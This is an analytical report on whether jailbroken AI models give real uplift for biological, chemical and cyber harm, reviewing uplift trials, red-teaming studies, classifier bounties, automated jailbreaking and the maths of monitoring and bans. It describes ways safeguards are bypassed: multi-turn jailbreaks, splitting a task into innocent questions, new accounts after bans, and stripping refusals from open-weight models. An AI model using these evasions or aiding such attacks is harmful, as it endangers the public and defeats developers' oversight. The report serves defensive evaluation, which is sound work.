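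The loss probably matters most for beginners, who cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trained biologist would notice more of the errors, and anyone can compare answers from several models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers deter misuse better than refusals do, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. A developer that gave such answers would also mislead honest researchers whom its safeguards had flagged by mistake.

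### Newer models and trained users

Both February studies used models from 2025. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote for the AI evaluator METR (2026) that four new leading models came out during the trial. He wants such a trial at least every six months. He doesn't think cost is the main obstacle, since this trial cost $1.9 million, less than a well-known biology benchmark, though it took a team of four people over a year. He also thinks such trials may underestimate what models can do in practice, because participants are slow to learn how to use them.

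Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Hong's participants, and they expect a new trial could find greater uplift. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus. Both findings concern the quality of the advice, and it is still unknown whether novices could carry it out.

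There is even less laboratory evidence about people with some training, who can ask better questions and catch more errors. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with a model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a significant difference, though the graders judged no plan fully viable. By contrast, Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants that found at most a mild, non-significant advantage. Both tests scored written work, so neither shows what the participants could do in a laboratory.

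Experts may also gain in a way that neither February study could detect. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now do some biological design work on their own, so an expert can test far more designs than before. The specialised design software often needs no jailbreak, because anyone can download it. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A jailbroken general-purpose model could supply the skill to operate them.

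Laboratory automation might also weaken the practical barrier. In one set of experiments in the same review, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. This was a narrow task that falls far short of making a weapon unsupervised.

### Chemistry

There is little direct evidence about chemical weapons. Hong and colleagues compared people doing biology work with and without a model, but no public trial appears to have done the same for chemistry.

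The available examples show what software can do in the hands of specialists. Researchers took a drug-discovery model, reversed its goal so that it sought toxicity, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. The model was not a chatbot and didn't need to be jailbroken. Two other systems, ChemCrow and Coscientist, combined GPT-4 with chemistry tools and laboratory hardware to plan and carry out syntheses. Chan and colleagues describe all three cases, which suggest that AI can help with chemistry but don't show that it could help a novice make and use a poison. Anthropic's demonstration drew out detailed answers about chemical weapons, but nobody tested whether a reader could follow them.

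The biology results may not carry over to chemical weapons, because making a chemical agent takes different skills and equipment from growing cells, and the precursors are under different controls.

### Cyberattacks, where the model can do the work itself

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack without a skilled person, so correct output is much closer to actual harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

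AISI had spent five months building the network with a security firm and, unlike in its earlier networks, had not planted a way in. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

However, the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with alert staff might have noticed an intrusion that took 15 hours. Models also still fail at the hardest tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a test on real software and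 hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated "Elite".

The AISI result shows what an attacker would gain from a complete jailbreak of these models, not how likely one is. The jailbreak would have to keep working through hours of plainly offensive activity while classifiers checked the output and the developer monitored the account. If it did, the attacker would gain a lot of capability, at least for now, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network.

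In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had jailbroken Claude and used it against about thirty organisations, breaking into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The AI also made mistakes, and some of the login details it reported obtaining did not work.

It is hard to say how much of this was uplift. A state-backed group can break into companies without AI, and AI probably helped mainly by letting a few people attack many targets at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This measure suits cybercrime, where more attacks cause more harm, but it suits biological weapons less well because the worry there is that someone will do something they could not do at all before.

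### What misuse in biology has looked like so far

Anthropic's report covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users as scientists whose research could have supported weapons development. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case in which someone asked Claude to help write a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

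The case is weak evidence of uplift, though its subject is worrying. Claude did not help with the grant application, and even if it had, the help might have won the project funding without improving the applicant's laboratory skills. The work could support a weapon, but that does not prove that the scientist wanted one. The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 reporting on ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons and pathogens calls for similar caution. Their questions show an interest, which may or may not be sinister, but not whether the answers made anyone more able to cause harm.

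Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos models. This could be because Fable 5's safeguards work, but the model was on general sale for only part of the last three months the report covers. The report would also omit any jailbreak that Anthropic's monitoring missed.

The five biology cases raise a doubt about whether researchers have been studying the right users. Most uplift trials have studied novices, because they are numerous and could in principle gain the most from a model. But the users Anthropic found most concerning already had scientific training, and no public laboratory trial seems to have tested how much a current model would help people like them.

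## Whether models can withstand patient human attackers

By 2024, developers of several new language model defences reported that fewer than one attack in ten succeeded. They mostly tested with software that sent a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead gave experienced red teamers up to half an hour each to talk a model into complying. The red teamers succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests against defences that had allowed fewer than 10% of automated attacks to succeed.

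The team worked mainly at Scale AI, which does commercial red teaming. They tested four defences, all built on the same small open-weight model, with 240 harmful requests. Against three of the defences, human attackers beat the combined score of six automated attacks by 20 to 65 percentage points. The fourth defence's developers had reported no successful automated attacks, but human attackers broke it on 70.4% of requests. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and almost 92% of them needed more than one message.

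The comparison replaced software with people and single messages with conversations, so we can't tell from it which change mattered more. None of the four defences included a separate safety classifier. The red teamers had a harder time with biology. They struggled to get anything within 30 minutes from a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and Li and colleagues had to drop the time limit. Most of the red teamers had no training in biology, which suggests that patience helps less when an attacker doesn't know what to ask for.

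### More conversation, or just more tries

Leading models have changed a great deal since then, but many still resist attacks less well over a conversation than in a single prompt. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers with about 30,000 single prompts and 7,000 multi-turn attacks. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security and benefits when customers worry about it. Single prompts succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 8% to 88% of the time.

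The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro was 55 points higher in conversation than on single prompts, while the rates against all three of Amazon's Nova models were lower, by as much as 35 points. The lower rates probably reflect Cisco's choice of attacks more than any protection from a long conversation, because a patient attacker can always fall back on a single message that works.

It is also unclear how much the conversation itself contributes. An attacker who sends several messages gets several tries, and the extra tries alone might explain a higher success rate. The last column below roughly estimates how many independent tries at the single-prompt success rate would produce the multi-turn rate.

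| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn | Independent tries needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | About 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | About 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | About 7 |

Real tries are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so the true numbers would be higher. Still, the gaps are small enough that repetition could explain much of them. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn methods under equal conditions and found that success rates partly reflect how much searching the attacker is allowed to do. Whether an attack worked through repetition or through the conversation itself matters more to a developer than to an attacker who got the answer they wanted, because dozens of refused requests are much easier to notice than one smooth conversation.

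Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and other protections of a finished product, and their content categories included profanity and hate speech, so the rates do not measure how often someone could get weapons advice from a consumer chatbot. The rates also depended heavily on settings. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on.

A second Cisco test is more directly relevant to mass harm. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The 88% success rate in the headline is probably not specific to biology, since it matches the top of the range in the May study, which covered all kinds of content. "Information about biological weapons" can mean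 anything from published history to a working protocol. The test is reasonable evidence that safeguards in this area have gaps, but weak evidence about uplift.

### What investment in defence has bought

Anthropic has published the longest series of human tests. In the bounty it reported in February 2025, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype classifiers in that test refused too many harmless questions for everyday use. Anthropic then used a more practical version in the week-long public demonstration, where 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. No one succeeded in the first five days, and all four successes, including the one universal jailbreak, came in the last two.

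These totals are a weaker test of patience than they appear, because they average only 16 hours per person in the bounty and 11 in the demonstration, and a determined attacker could easily spend longer. But Anthropic also made the demonstration easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. The company also left its classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

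Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 2026 version. A lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. This helps with answers that look harmless on their own. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is less than half the effort that went into the 2025 demonstration, so the absence of a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that the system is stronger. The clearer gain is that the system adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, which makes it much easier for a company to leave switched on.

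The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long it took to jailbreak two models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

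A fortyfold increase in six months is good evidence that defence works, but seven hours is still only about one working day. The gains are also uneven. Davies, who leads the red team, said that his team took about five hours to break one model on biology and about 10 minutes to break it on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it", because attackers are improving too.

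His team has broken every model it has tested, which supports his view at least for models released up to October 2025, where the trends report's coverage ends. AISI also found that the models it jailbroke answered nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. Anthropic, however, has seen some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32%. An expert with time to choose can presumably avoid the methods that reduce accuracy the most.

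More recent results are mixed. In the spring of 2026, Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 withstood AISI's testing before launch, which may make it the first exception to the institute's record. But Anthropic gave only the combined hours for all testers, so outsiders can't tell how long AISI's experts had.

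FAR.AI's July 2026 tests put a price on the differences between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's own automated tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
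| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

These figures measure what a low-effort attacker can achieve by letting the software run, so they are weak evidence about a patient expert. FAR.AI found that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A cost of $14,000 would deter a curious teenager, but it is a small sum for a criminal group or a government. These limitations do less to explain the gap between the models, since FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four. Every weakness it found also had a known defence.

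### When software is the patient attacker

In Li's study, people did much better than machines. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Anthropic had results that suggested the opposite. Human testers in a biology bounty had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built on Claude, found a more severe jailbreak than the people had in 23 of 24 biology set-ups and tied with them in the other.

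Anvil was also fast. In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that Anthropic tried, taking between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours. In a separate test of whether a model would leak its private reasoning, Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak, while human experts needed about 102,200.

This makes the long human tests less reassuring. If software can find in an afternoon what people missed in seven weeks, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak may mostly reflect the limits of the people. However, Anvil's biology results concern severity, and a severe jailbreak need not be universal. Developers can also use such a tool first and fix what it finds before release. An outsider running a similar tool against a live service would have to send hundreds of suspicious requests from accounts that the developer can close.

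### Harmless questions that add up

Some researchers think that people could misuse even a model that no one could jailbreak. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that someone can often work out a forbidden answer by combining several permitted ones. Unlike in a multi-turn jailbreak such as Crescendo, the model never outputs the forbidden answer, so an output filter has nothing to catch.

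Their measure of success is therefore how much the attacker learns. Let *p*₀ be the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a dangerous question beforehand, and *p*₁ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

Multiplying by *p*₁ keeps the score low when the attacker still doesn't know the answer. With natural logarithms, an increase from 10% to 90% confidence scores about 1.98, while an increase from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is also ninefold, scores only 0.02.

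Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, with a filter on both the questions and the answers. Innocent-looking questions extracted about twice as much biology information as an established jailbreak method and triggered the filter less often. In chemistry, the advantage was statistically significant with only one of the two attacking models they used. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from running a laboratory project, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the principle than for how dangerous such attacks are.

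They also proved that any complete defence makes a model less useful. Suppose a developer limits how much each answer can leak by giving a real answer only some of the time and a blank one otherwise. In the simplest case, ten questions can leak at most ten times the limit for one. To give the same guarantee against someone who asks a hundred questions instead of ten, the developer has to make the limit per question ten times stricter. The stricter limit applies to everyone, so real answers become ten times rarer for honest users too.

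The proof assumes that the defence judges each question without knowing what the same person asked before, but account monitoring can use the whole history.

### How monitoring makes patience costly

A refusal does little to hinder an attacker unless the developer tracks repeated attempts and limits them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's new classifier blocks roughly 99% of attempts that use the Amazon technique. If a classifier blocked 99% of independent attempts, an attacker who made a hundred of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

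An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with chance *s* = 0.02, and each failed attempt leads the developer to ban the attacker with chance *d* = 0.10. Every attempt then ends in success (2%), in a ban (0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8%) or in another try. The attempts that only lead to another try don't affect which of the other two outcomes comes first, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is

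*s* / (*s* + *d* − *sd*) = 0.02 / 0.118 ≈ 17%.

Without bans, the same attacker has a 64% chance after 50 attempts and 98% after 200, and success becomes practically certain.

If a harmful project has ten steps and each needs a new narrow jailbreak, the attacker has to succeed ten times in a row with a 17% chance each time, and the chance of finishing falls to about 2 in 100 million. With a universal jailbreak the attacker has to succeed only once, so the chance stays at 17%. This is the best argument for the laboratories' focus on universal jailbreaks, and it partly answers the worry that several narrow ones would do just as well.

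However, the argument depends on several assumptions. It assumes that attempts are independent, so the attacker learns nothing from failure, although skilled people are good at learning from it. It also assumes that a universal jailbreak keeps working unnoticed after its discovery, which favours the attacker. Most importantly, it assumes that the ban holds. If a banned attacker can open a new account and carry on from the same step, they incur an average of 4.9 bans per jailbreak and 49 over the whole project. That would be a nuisance, and 49 linked accounts might attract an investigator, but the project would no longer be nearly impossible. A ban by one company also doesn't stop the attacker from moving to a rival's weaker model.

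The result is also very sensitive to detection. If the developer bans the attacker after 1% of failures instead of 10%, the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 2 in 100 million to about 2 in 100. Harmless-looking questions are dangerous because they give the developer little to detect. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that looks for patterns across a user's separate conversations, but attacks that split up a harmful task could still often evade it.

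### Open-weight models

None of this applies to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. In the worked example, *d* is then zero, so a patient attacker always succeeds eventually. The attacker may not need much patience. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that the developer cannot repair a weakness once people have downloaded the model.

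The model's capability then limits what the attacker can do. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards might therefore only have to wait several months for an open-weight model of similar capability.

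AISI still sees value in the delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". While only well-guarded models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use it too and governments can prepare. For biology, which has no equivalent of a software patch, a more lasting approach may be to leave hazardous material out of a model's training data, so a jailbreak has less to release. AISI describes early evidence that this can work without harming a model's other abilities, but it is not yet clear how precise developers can be.
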